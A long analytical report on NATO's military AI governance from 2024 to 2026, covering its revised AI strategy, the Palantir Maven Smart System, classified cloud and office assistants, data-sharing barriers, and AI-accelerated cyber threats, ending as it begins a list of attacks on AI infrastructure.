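NATO's Paul Lynch described such a situation, according to Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*. Two Allies each train a model on their own satellite or aerial images, with different labels and priorities, then send conflicting intelligence reports to the same NATO commander. To decide which report to believe, the commander's staff would need to know what data each model was trained on and how it performed in tests, and governments are often reluctant to share this information. Compatible file formats would not help with the decision.

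CSIS warned in 2024 that data sharing between partners' systems "will not be straightforward", and it was still a problem two years later. In November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, said AI could now help different countries' weapon systems communicate. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* reported him as saying that the technology existed but that Allies could not yet share classified data on a large scale. He suggested AI might help with this too, by masking sensitive details and passing on only what an operation requires.

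### Monitoring, convergence and norms

NATO promises "360-degree monitoring" of trends in AI and data technology, including how potential adversaries use AI. It also calls for scenario planning and "anticipatory governance", which means preparing rules before a technology is in wide use. The Digital Policy Committee now oversees a permanent programme for part of this work, called Strategic Foresight Analysis, which covers opportunities better than risks. Its analysts use an AI-assisted platform to follow new technologies and record promising products. According to NATO, Allies receive regular briefings and a selection of products to consider.

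NATO also wants "measures for addressing convergence" between AI and other emerging technologies. Convergence means that two technologies together can do something neither could do alone. For example, a cheap drone can attack without a pilot if AI recognises its targets, and can join a swarm if AI coordinates it with other drones. Herzog and Kunertova cite the Russian KUB-BLA drone, which depends on AI to identify targets. NATO writes a separate strategy or plan for each technology, so a danger that involves two of them could be left out of both. The summary does not specify which combinations concern NATO or what the measures would be.

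The revised strategy lists as an outcome an "increased contribution" to international norms for responsible military AI. Many others were already working on such norms, but none had made binding rules. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, reviewed three initiatives from 2023: an international summit on responsible military AI in the Netherlands, an American political declaration, and a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. She found that all three mainly sought to build non-binding coalitions around "watered-down or abstract norms". The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes military AI.

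The summary refers to NATO's "convening power", meaning its ability to bring governments together, and adds that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". This is presumably the resolution of March 2024, an odd model for a military alliance because it covers only AI outside the military domain. NATO could make a more practical contribution, which the summary does not mention. Its members buy equipment together and already follow common technical standards, so they could write a norm into a contract or a test.

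### New concerns

The summary opens with generative AI and the "near-limitless volume" of material it can produce. The principle of reliability is hard to apply to frontier models because it ties testing to "explicit, well-defined use cases". A program that recognises tanks has one use, but a frontier model can summarise a report, write software or propose a plan, and its users keep finding new uses. NATO could test each application separately, for example a tool that only summarises maintenance reports, and forbid its use for anything else, but the summary contains no such rule.

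NATO also warns that good public data for training AI models may become scarce. Developers train large models on text and images from the internet, so a shortage would affect both civilian and military users. NATO has a more immediate problem with its own data. Nguyen listed "low availability and lack of quality data" among the main challenges. The presentation describes a pilot scheme in which Allies and NATO bodies would share public and unclassified information, labelled for use in training. The scheme would help with some tasks, but much of the most useful military data is classified.

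The 2024 summary covers energy and computing power in a single clause. It mentions the energy demands of AI but not the physical protection of the equipment it runs on. Large models run in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and can become targets in a war. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a March 2026 report from the Atlantic Council, Dominika Kunertova describes AI as depending on data, algorithms and computing power, each of which an enemy can attack. Hackers might steal a model or poison its training data, while missiles or saboteurs could damage data centres, cables and satellites.

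Military use of civilian products raises what NATO calls "technical and governance issues". A commercial tool may rely on a constant internet connection, which soldiers often lack. Its owner may also change the terms of use. Csernatoni notes that in January 2024 OpenAI lifted its explicit ban on using its technology for weapons development and warfare. A company could also tighten its rules during a conflict. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* reported similar worries in November 2026 about Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite network, after access to it was restricted. In the 2024 summary, NATO plans to work more closely with non-traditional defence suppliers and wants to help Allies keep access to vital components. Using more suppliers could reduce dependence on any one company, but not if Allies all build on the same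 few frontier models.

The summary also mentions "accountability in human-machine teaming". Suppose a program ranks possible targets and an officer with two minutes to decide approves the first one. If the ranking was wrong, the officer is formally responsible but had little chance to notice the error. Csernatoni describes expert findings that the speed, complexity and opacity of autonomous weapons make human control over particular attacks "increasingly meaningless".

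Better testing could reduce this problem. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), a summary written for participants in the international talks on responsible military AI, recommends giving more weight to the human part of a system during tests. It notes that operators regularly surprise designers by how they use equipment or by not using it at all. A test of the ranking program alone would not show this, so testers would need to put real officers in front of it, under realistic time pressure, and measure how often they catch its mistakes. NATO's summary devotes an outcome to testing but does not connect testing with human operators.

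NATO's longest warning is about disinformation. It says AI-enabled information operations could affect elections, divide the alliance, demoralise societies and armed forces in a conflict, and lower trust in institutions. It also names "the weaponization of gendered narratives" and gender-based violence that technology makes easier. The summary defines neither term. The first would include a campaign of false sexual stories meant to drive a female politician or officer out of public life, and the second would include fake sexual images of her.

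In its announcement, NATO said the strategy identified AI-enabled disinformation as a concern "for the first time". That is true of disinformation as a wider threat to democracies, but the 2021 summary had already mentioned it, though only as a way to make the public distrust military AI. In that summary, Allies promised to "seek to prevent and counter" such efforts, partly through their own public communication, with NATO's support as required. The 2024 summary describes a much larger threat but contains no comparable promise to counter it. It mentions only foresight, analysis and NATO's influence on international norms.

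### The promises of November 2023

As David van Weel had promised, NATO reviewed the strategy in 2024 and covered generative AI, finishing less than eight months after his announcement. The language on generative AI is general, and Breaking Defense noted that NATO did not say how it should use the technology.

Van Weel had also promised to make the text "as public as we can". Whether NATO kept that promise is hard to judge without seeing what it withheld. The 2024 summary includes the list of outcomes that NATO left out in 2021, so outsiders know more about what the alliance wants to achieve. They still cannot read the full strategy, even though its six principles are meant to guide companies that have no access to NATO documents. The summary contains no finished certification standard.

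Cyber defence is the biggest gap in the 2024 summary. C4ISRNET had presented the update as partly a response to cyberattacks, but the summary does not contain "cyber" or "critical infrastructure", both of which appeared in the 2021 version. It also does not discuss the risk that staff might leak secret information through a generative model. NATO may have dealt with these matters in its separate cyber defence policies or in the unpublished text, but a reader who knew the strategy only from the announcement would expect the summary to cover them.

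### Deadlines, money and responsibility

The commitments in defence planning are the easiest part of the strategy to measure, because that process already includes regular reviews. NATO could also count the use cases that have moved into service, the people it has trained, the standards it has issued and the test centres that can assess AI. It would be much harder to measure whether NATO has a "deeper understanding" of AI or has made an "increased contribution" to international norms.

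Six of the nine outcomes use comparative terms such as "growing", "increasingly" or "deeper", but the summary gives no baseline for any of them. One new template in a year would meet the goal of "a growing range" of tools. NATO could have provided baselines by publishing the number of use cases, standards or suitable test centres it had in July 2024.

The public summary sets no deadline or budget for any outcome. It names some programmes that will help, including DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund and a programme for scientific cooperation, but it does not make anyone responsible for any outcome. It also does not mention the Data and AI Review Board. The full strategy may assign responsibility for outcomes, and the board's own terms still apply. Critics of the 2021 strategy had already complained about missing funds and unclear responsibilities, and the new summary does not address either complaint.

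NATO sometimes publishes deadlines. Its plan for the rapid adoption of new technology, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, allows at most 24 months to bring new products into Allied forces.

### How analysts read the text

Breaking Defense described the strategy as "relatively optimistic" about generative AI. NATO warned about disinformation but called it "vital" to use the new technologies "as soon as possible", where applicable. It also acknowledged that it still had to learn who could test AI and how. One paragraph of the summary calls on NATO to "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner", but the summary does not state whether adoption or the work on testing comes first.

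Generative AI makes this tension worse. Testers can count a classifier's errors on thousands of labelled images, but they cannot list every question a user might ask a chatbot, and a fluent answer may be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. Waiting for perfect tests would mean never using the technology, while rivals and criminals use it freely.

American practice in 2024 offered a partial solution. US defence and intelligence agencies mostly used language models to summarise contracts, logistics data and reports, according to Breaking Defense. The head of General Atomics, which makes the Predator drone, suggested using them to write operating manuals, which is slow and tedious for people. The agencies discouraged staff from using public chatbots for work, because these could give false answers, learn from poisoned data or pass sensitive information to their developers, and were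 building or trying out their own closed systems. NATO could likewise have allowed quick adoption for low-risk office work and required strict tests before any use in operations. Its 2021 strategy already distinguished those levels of use, but the 2024 summary does not apply the distinction to generative AI.

In *NATO Updates AI Strategy and Includes Emphasis on AI Safety* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the revised strategy's attention to responsible development but described NATO's framework and others like it as "more aspirational than concrete". It wanted organisations such as NATO to write firm safety policies and the US Congress to pass a law. NATO could write such policies for its own agencies.

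Around the time of the summit, CSIS was still discussing the 2021 principles rather than the revision, but its main warning applies to both. A NATO video had presented AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making", and CSIS replied that AI could just as easily add to the confusion of war if commanders applied it haphazardly. It recommended that developers and military experts work together from the start and that commanders learn how models fail. It also expected the EU's AI Act to affect many military systems in practice, because the same products have civilian uses, and urged NATO to work more closely with the EU.

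*Navigating the AI frontier* (2025), an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, draws on the war in Ukraine to argue that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations such as NATO. It attributes this to the blurred line between civilian and military technology, the war's drawing of civilian life into the fighting, and the growing autonomy of weapons. It expects steps that influence behaviour to be more feasible in the short term. On that view, the revised strategy's templates, training and shared practices are a realistic choice, even if they look weak beside a binding rule.

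The Atlantic Council report, which Kunertova prepared in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, focuses more on how well people use AI. It calls humans the most vulnerable element because they fall for deceptive messages, make biased judgments and may lose skills as machines take over tasks. In one scenario, political and military leaders overestimate the short-term benefits of AI and neglect the long-term risks, and countries race for advantages that do not exist. This worry is reasonable for a strategy that calls for adopting AI "as soon as possible".

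The report recommends that NATO develop standards for continuous AI training, a code of conduct for its dealings with technology companies, and a framework that puts military objectives ahead of abstract benchmark scores. The 2024 strategy had already called for a better-trained workforce and closer cooperation with industry. The report was still recommending training standards and a code of conduct in March 2026, which suggests that NATO's work in both areas was far from complete.

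## 2025 to mid-2026: AI systems enter NATO's work

In its 2024 strategy, NATO called for more AI projects to move from trials into everyday use. The largest project to make that move is Maven Smart System NATO, command software from the American company Palantir. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO headquarters in Norway that directs exercises, described it as NATO's first AI-enabled system for commanding forces in war. NATO bought it in March 2025 and cleared it for full use on its classified network in June 2026. In the same period, NATO ordered a classified cloud for a training centre it shares with Ukraine and developed AI assistants for its office staff.

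### The purchase of Maven

NATO's communications and information agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. Only six months passed between outlining the requirement and buying the system, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) quotes Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London think tank, calling this "insane by defence standards". Sylvia said that military software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is usually out of date by then.

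The purchase was probably quick partly because NATO held no competition. A SHAPE representative told the defence publisher Janes (2025) that the Allies had agreed to a sole-source purchase, and that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. A proven product was less likely to fail than a new one. But a competition would have shown how European products compared with Maven, and Allies still disagree about the choice of supplier.

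### How Maven gathers and presents data

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the system, but it covers the American version, and NATO's may differ in its data and functions. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones and satellites were collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. For comparison, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The Pentagon's data also came from separate systems that often could not exchange it. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

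Maven first combines these sources on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Such data can include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. AI models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and analysts check the labels. If a user selects a target, the software lists aircraft or weapons that could strike it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models let users question the system in ordinary language and can look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections.

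The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the American version of Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence about its accuracy, because a wrong label in an exercise cannot kill real civilians. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates.

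At SHAPE, Maven tracks Allied troops on NATO's eastern flank, detects Russian movements, identifies gaps in the defences and recommends where to move units. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on reporting by The Times, adds that work that once took hours can now take minutes and that the system would also help choose targets in a war. NATO's version supports language models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta.

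The software can also enforce limits that countries put on their data. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI in the small SHAPE team that runs Maven, gave the example of a commercial satellite image that a country marks "not for targeting". Previously, NATO relied on staff to read the mark and obey it. In Maven, the team can attach a machine-readable tag that keeps the image out of the targeting screens, according to *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article from AFCEA, a defence communications association. The tag stays with the image when it moves to another system. This is a practical form of the traceability that NATO's principles require, but it works only if somebody tags the image correctly.

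### The users and the milestone of June 2026

NATO brought Maven into use in stages. The Joint Warfare Centre trained selected staff in August 2025. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, told Janes that SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had the system, but that NATO was only beginning to understand what it could do.

By June 2026 the team had connected 15 other NATO systems to Maven, and users had built nearly 50 applications on it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reported these figures from a speech by the team's American director, Colonel Arnel David. Palantir's engineers supply the underlying software, while military staff write many of the programs they need. David later said Maven had more than 10,000 users, but that figure does not distinguish people who depend on it from those who have only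 opened an account.

On 22 June 2026 Maven reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability", meaning it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately approved it for the classified network. David said the approval covered "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities", according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO had tried the software in several exercises, including Steadfast Deterrence in spring 2026, where it automated some of the scripting and the opposing side's responses.

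Some trade publications dropped the word "technical". For instance, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported "full operational capability". The term with "technical" is more informative, because Maven had passed technical and security checks but NATO still had to install it across the command's subordinate headquarters. NATO's announcement does not mention the Data and AI Review Board or the six principles. The board may have examined Maven internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the most important AI system in the NATO Enterprise has passed the checks that NATO created the board to design.

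### A classified cloud for the centre with Ukraine

The Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025. Its NATO and Ukrainian staff study Russia's war against Ukraine and help the alliance and Ukraine apply its lessons. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that NCIA had chosen it to supply the centre with a cloud for classified work, under a contract worth several million dollars.

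The cloud is "air-gapped", meaning that it has no connection to the internet, so an attacker would have to get in another way, such as with an infected memory stick. The Stuxnet virus reportedly reached Iran's nuclear sites this way. The hardware stays on NATO territory, under the agency's control. The system includes Google's Gemini models and machine translation, though perhaps not every feature of the online version, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025).

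NATO wants the cloud mainly to support AI. A language model cannot search reports stored on unconnected computers. *Testing NATO Tech*, a leaflet from Allied Command Transformation, which leads NATO's modernisation, explains that NATO can combine classified data with AI tools once the data is in a cloud, and that it will try this first at JATEC. An analyst there might ask for every Ukrainian report on a new Russian drone and get a translated summary. Google planned to install the system within months, but NATO does not appear to have announced that the centre is using it.

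The rest of NATO may struggle to do the same. A June 2025 RUSI report, cited by Breaking Defense, found that European rules on cloud computing are extensive and often conflict, and that Allies do not agree on what makes a cloud "sovereign". One government may accept an American company's servers if they are on its own soil and run by its own staff, while another may want a supplier that is not subject to American law. These differences slow purchases and make the systems harder to connect afterwards.

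### Assistants for office staff

NATO's other AI tools do more ordinary work. The simplest is AI FELIX, which reads incoming official mail, labels each document by author, subject and classification, and sends it to the right team. Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI FELIX cut processing time by 80 percent and that the command expected the tool to support more than 20,000 users.

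AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant) answers questions in ordinary language on NATO's classified network. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, first searching hundreds of thousands of NATO files for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer based on those passages and cites the documents they came from. Officers can check these sources, but the citations do not show whether the search missed a more recent document. The developers planned to add drafting, and eventually teams of AI agents that would do research and prepare briefings for each officer.

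AI CLAIRE helps the people who maintain NATO's standards and doctrine. It searches by meaning, so a query for "protecting convoys" could find a passage on escorting supply vehicles that never uses the word "convoy". This could help an editor find all the documents that need revision when a rule changes.

These tools are a sensible place to start because an officer can easily correct a misfiled letter or a poor summary, as long as nobody passes the mistake on to an operation. Allied Command Transformation claims that FELIX labels documents better than people do, but it publishes no error rates for any of the three tools. The command develops these assistants and also co-chairs the Data and AI Review Board, which oversees their responsible use. This gives the board practical knowledge but makes independent checks more important.

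### The policies that set the pace

The Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025 gives NATO and its members at most 24 months to bring a new product into use. Maven met that limit, taking about 21 months from the first outline of the requirement to the June 2026 milestone. But Maven was a mature product that several armed forces already used. A start-up with a prototype would have much more testing to do in the same time.

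Officials want to buy faster because requirements go out of date. Claudio Palestini, who works on technology adoption at NATO headquarters, said NATO sometimes awards a contract and then finds that the requirements are "perhaps obsolete". One remedy he mentioned was to lease a system or pay for a service that the supplier keeps up to date. Raffaele Rotella of NCIA said the alliance was adopting AI "faster than many assume, but not yet fast enough". AFCEA's *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration* (2026) reported both comments from a conference in Brussels in June 2026.

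NATO can adopt products quickly without testing them less. Palestini said it also wanted to try them in realistic conditions and see how they fit into its command systems. NATO's Task Force X sends new technology, including AI and uncrewed vehicles, to work alongside military forces. It began in the Baltic Sea, and NATO planned to extend it to the Arctic and the central Mediterranean. Trials like these can expose problems that laboratory tests would miss. But the plan's deadline applies to adoption, so there is a risk that testing will be cut short when a project runs late.

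The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 also favours speed. It commits NATO to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the six principles. In 2021 the Allies and NATO had committed to follow the principles in every AI application. The new phrase is weaker, because an official can consider a principle and then set it aside. It does not cancel the older commitment, but it gives a project manager under time pressure less reason to check.

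The Digital Strategy is advisory for member states until they join NATO's shared mission networks, when it becomes binding. Their systems must meet the common technical standards from the outset, so a country that wants to take part in a NATO operation has to plan years ahead. The rules cover how a country connects its systems and labels its data, but they do not oblige it to share a particular report, because the strategy preserves national control over data.

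NATO has also named some indicators of progress, which the public summary of its 2024 AI strategy lacked. They include:

- the percentage of NATO missions that use cloud services
- the gains in effectiveness that NATO attributes to AI and automated decision support
- how well its interoperability measures work
- whether designers build in security and privacy controls from the start
- how many staff take part in digital leadership programmes and earn certificates.

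The strategy sets no target for any of its named indicators. The indicator on AI will be difficult to measure. If a headquarters plans an operation faster after installing Maven, the reason may be Maven, better training or an easier operation. NATO could get a clearer answer in exercises by giving the same task to one team with the software and another without it, then comparing their speed and mistakes. None of the named indicators measures errors or compliance with the six principles, though NATO plans to define more indicators.

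### Barriers to sharing data

Maven and the cloud are only as useful as the data that countries put into them. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and one of NATO's senior intelligence officials, told an intelligence conference in Colorado that commercial intelligence, such as images from private satellites, reaches NATO's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways". Breaking Defense reported the speech in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

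Lynch blamed the rules more than the technology. NATO has 32 national classification systems, and many of its legal and contractual arrangements are older than the satellites and AI models that now produce the intelligence. He wanted new policies on the use of data, guides to classification, standard contracts and rules on who may see what.

An invented example shows why all of these are needed. One Ally buys satellite images under a licence that covers only its own forces. Its AI model finds missile launchers in them, and the Ally wants to warn NATO. Its officers must first work out whether the licence covers a report based on the images, how secret the report is, and whether all 32 Allies may read it. If the contract and the classification guide already answer these questions, the warning can go out in minutes. Otherwise, somebody has to ask for an exception.

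AI adds questions about the model itself, including what confidence level its output must reach before anyone acts on it. Lynch called for common documentation of models, so that each report would include details of the model behind it in a standard form. Military Times reported that he wanted "one common AI model" for all partners, but this is probably a misunderstanding, because Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation". Governments could agree on a standard form much more easily than on a single model.

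Maven's tags can enforce a rule only after the Allies have agreed on it. If two Allies use the same label for different restrictions, the software will apply the wrong restriction to one of them. Lynch thought NATO had about three years to settle such matters before the technology outpaced its rules. He was fairly hopeful, because the alliance has long experience setting common standards for air defence and data formats.

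### Reliance on one supplier

Palantir's role has become the most disputed part of NATO's AI work. David says that NATO has "full sovereignty" over Maven because it owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Britain and Europe, says the company has no back door and no "kill switch" that would let it turn the system off. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, adds that Mosley compared Palantir to the maker of Microsoft Word, which cannot read what its customers write.

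These assurances address the fear that Palantir could read or block NATO's data, but they do not show that NATO could easily stop using Palantir's software. NATO would still need someone to maintain the software, and if it switched, it would have to rebuild every application its staff had built on Maven. Mosley said that a visitor to SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on every screen, according to Forsal.pl. The company also wants to supply software for a planned NATO missile defence system.

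Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation said in 2026 that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir. He saw a danger in depending on one supplier and wanted companies to build interoperable systems so that Allies could switch between them. *NATO tippjuht*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, also quotes him telling European firms that they must offer something useful within months or years, not a decade.

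Several governments are looking for alternatives to Palantir, the maker of Maven. France tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in June 2026, and a deputy chief of its army staff asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". The Dutch lower house called for Palantir's products to be replaced within two years. Spain's government told companies in which the state holds a stake to exclude Palantir from future contracts. According to ERR's *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks*, six countries, including Germany and Canada, have shown interest in Artemis AI, a system that the French company Thales built for the French army. One of the system's designers contrasted it with Palantir's "black box".

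A European supplier would not necessarily solve the problem. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning in German government notes that Arcadia would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France. The search for alternatives to Palantir was still going on in November 2026, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026). Some officials admitted that no European product matched Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

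In its Digital Strategy, NATO wants to reduce "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier. But it also prefers to obtain digital tools as services from industry or Allies, or else to reuse or buy existing products, and to build its own only as a last resort. That preference favours large companies with finished products, which is in tension with the aim of reducing lock-in.

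Support for several AI models makes NATO less dependent on any one model supplier. The American version of Maven had relied on models from a single company, Anthropic. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, a senior official said it could not simply "turn on a few other models", because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. NATO can change models more easily if it has already connected several, but all of them still run on Palantir's platform. NATO could test how dependent it is on that platform by trying to move some data and a few applications to another system during an exercise.

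### Human judgement

Maven leaves the decision to strike to a person but automates much of the work around it. According to Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, Palantir's software can be set up to connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves a target. Lubecke thinks future battles will require this kind of speed. He said machines must communicate directly and "the human can only get involved when they have to", but that people must keep enough control to change the outcome if a battle goes badly. Morley was more cautious and wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints.

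The principle of governability would allow Lubecke's approach as long as people can notice a fault and intervene, but they may not have enough time to do so. The Dutch legal scholar Jessica Dorsey pointed to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, in which US forces used the American version of Maven. According to Kort.news, she said the attackers hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, leaving an average of 70 seconds to verify each one.

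The arithmetic is right, but 70 seconds is the average interval between targets, which would equal the checking time only if one person checked them all in turn. Twenty people working in parallel without a break would have had about 23 minutes for each target, and 200 people would have had almost four hours. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began, although those checks can go out of date. Dorsey's concern is still reasonable, because armies can use software like Maven to cut the number of people checking targets as well as to work faster.

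NATO has not published rules on how long its own staff must spend on a target that Maven suggests, or what they must check. During exercises, it could record how long staff look at each suggestion and how often they reject one. Testers could also add some false targets to the data. If officers approved most of the false targets within a few seconds, NATO would know before a war that the human check was failing.

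## 2025 to 2026: new threats from AI

While NATO was installing AI in its headquarters, frontier models became much better at breaking into computer networks. By mid-2026 the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI could find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. In a US government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 aims in general terms to guard against adversarial use of AI, but its public summary does not mention cyberattacks.

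### Cyberattack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files. Specialists look for vulnerabilities by studying the code and trying unusual inputs, which is slow when a program has millions of lines. A frontier model can read the code much faster, suggest where a mistake may be, write a test for it and try again if the test fails. Many copies of the model can search at once. Models can also help write an exploit, a method for taking advantage of the vulnerability.

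Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said in December 2026 that years could once pass between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it, and that defenders could take weeks or months to fix one. He said AI could now cut the time to "hours, even minutes", according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Digi24's *NATO avertizează că IA reduce drastic termenele de reacție* reported that he had said in May that the time could fall from perhaps weeks to a few hours. Both statements are rough estimates of what could happen, so the drop from "years" is not a measurement.

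Defenders have more to do than attackers once a flaw is known. The supplier has to write a patch to correct the software. The network's owner then has to test the patch, schedule downtime and install the patch on every machine. Patching military networks can take longer, because a ship at sea or a system with no internet connection cannot simply download an update.

Suppose a headquarters needs 30 days to test and install a patch after a flaw becomes known. Attackers who need 60 days to exploit the flaw would be too late, but attackers who need two hours would have almost 30 days to get in. Even if the headquarters worked twice as fast, these faster attackers would still have almost 15 days. At 30 days per patch, 12 serious flaws a year would leave about one unpatched at any time (12 × 30/365), and 120 would leave about ten.

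Ellermann-Kingombe said in May that defenders might have to fix flaws within minutes of finding them. That would leave hardly any time for testing, and a faulty change can do as much damage as an attack. The US transportation secretary blamed a misconfigured router for a nationwide halt to air traffic, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. If NATO wants AI to install patches at that speed, it will have to decide which changes the software may make without human approval. The summary of the revised strategy does not address this, although the reliability principle requires NATO to test the AI system itself.

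Some evidence suggests that attacks have already increased. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported large rises in breaches, many between 30 and 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. However, the firms compared October with different periods, and many sell protection against attacks.

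The survey also cannot show how much of the rise AI caused. When a journalist asked how many AI-assisted attacks NATO had detected, Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency NCIA, gave no number and said it was difficult to tell attacks by people from attacks that used AI agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). The US cyber agency CISA has nevertheless warned that attackers are using AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported.

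The same models help defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects the networks of EU institutions, used frontier models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent as genuine. That rate matters because maintainers have little time for false alarms. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, and the figure does not show how many flaws the models missed or how long the repairs took.

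Defenders cannot always find a flaw before attackers do. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik issued fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked attacks it had already observed. Attackers had apparently found at least one way into the routers before the fixes were ready.

Ellermann-Kingombe called the present a "transition stage" in which attackers can exploit weak older software much faster. If he is right, the danger may ease as defenders use AI to clean up old code. How soon that happens depends on both the models and patching, which is slow. In the meantime, even flaws found by well-meaning researchers can cause disruption. In October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP, The Business Times reported.

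Browne said NATO's annual spending on protecting its digital systems had risen to about ten times its earlier level, between tens of millions and nearly hundreds of millions of dollars, but did not say how long the increase took. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cyber models through NCIA, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a month.

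NATO can use these tools on its own networks, but it does not provide cyber security for the Allies. National services hold almost all the alliance's cyber capabilities, and some smaller countries have few, according to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. An attacker may therefore be able to reach shared information through a poorly defended national system, and better models at NATO headquarters cannot fix that weakness.

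NATO is also behind in adding AI to its cyber training, which it said in 2023 it would do the following year. About 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in the exercise Cyber Coalition 2026, in which teams spent seven days defending virtual versions of their own countries. Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, told The Irish Times that "at the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise". The planners had security and ethical concerns about using it.

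In a smaller step, participants in Crossed Swords 2026, an exercise run by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, built AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them. NATO could go further by letting an AI agent attack a sealed-off practice network. Teams would then find out whether their procedures work when an attacker tries again within seconds.

### Attacks on the Allies' own AI

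AI systems are themselves becoming targets. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs tens of thousands of decoys that imitate commonly attacked systems. Attempts against these decoys to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). The figures do not show how many real systems attackers entered, but they suggest that a military connecting AI software to the internet should expect attackers to find it quickly.

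The Atlantic Council report of March 2026 looks at what such attacks could mean for NATO over the next decade. Its author, Kunertova, reviewed published work and interviewed experts, tested the first conclusions at a closed workshop in Washington with policy specialists and scholars, and then wrote scenarios. The report's findings, including its rankings of threats, are therefore informed judgments rather than counts of real attacks.

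The report gives details of how an enemy could attack the data, algorithms and computing power on which AI depends:

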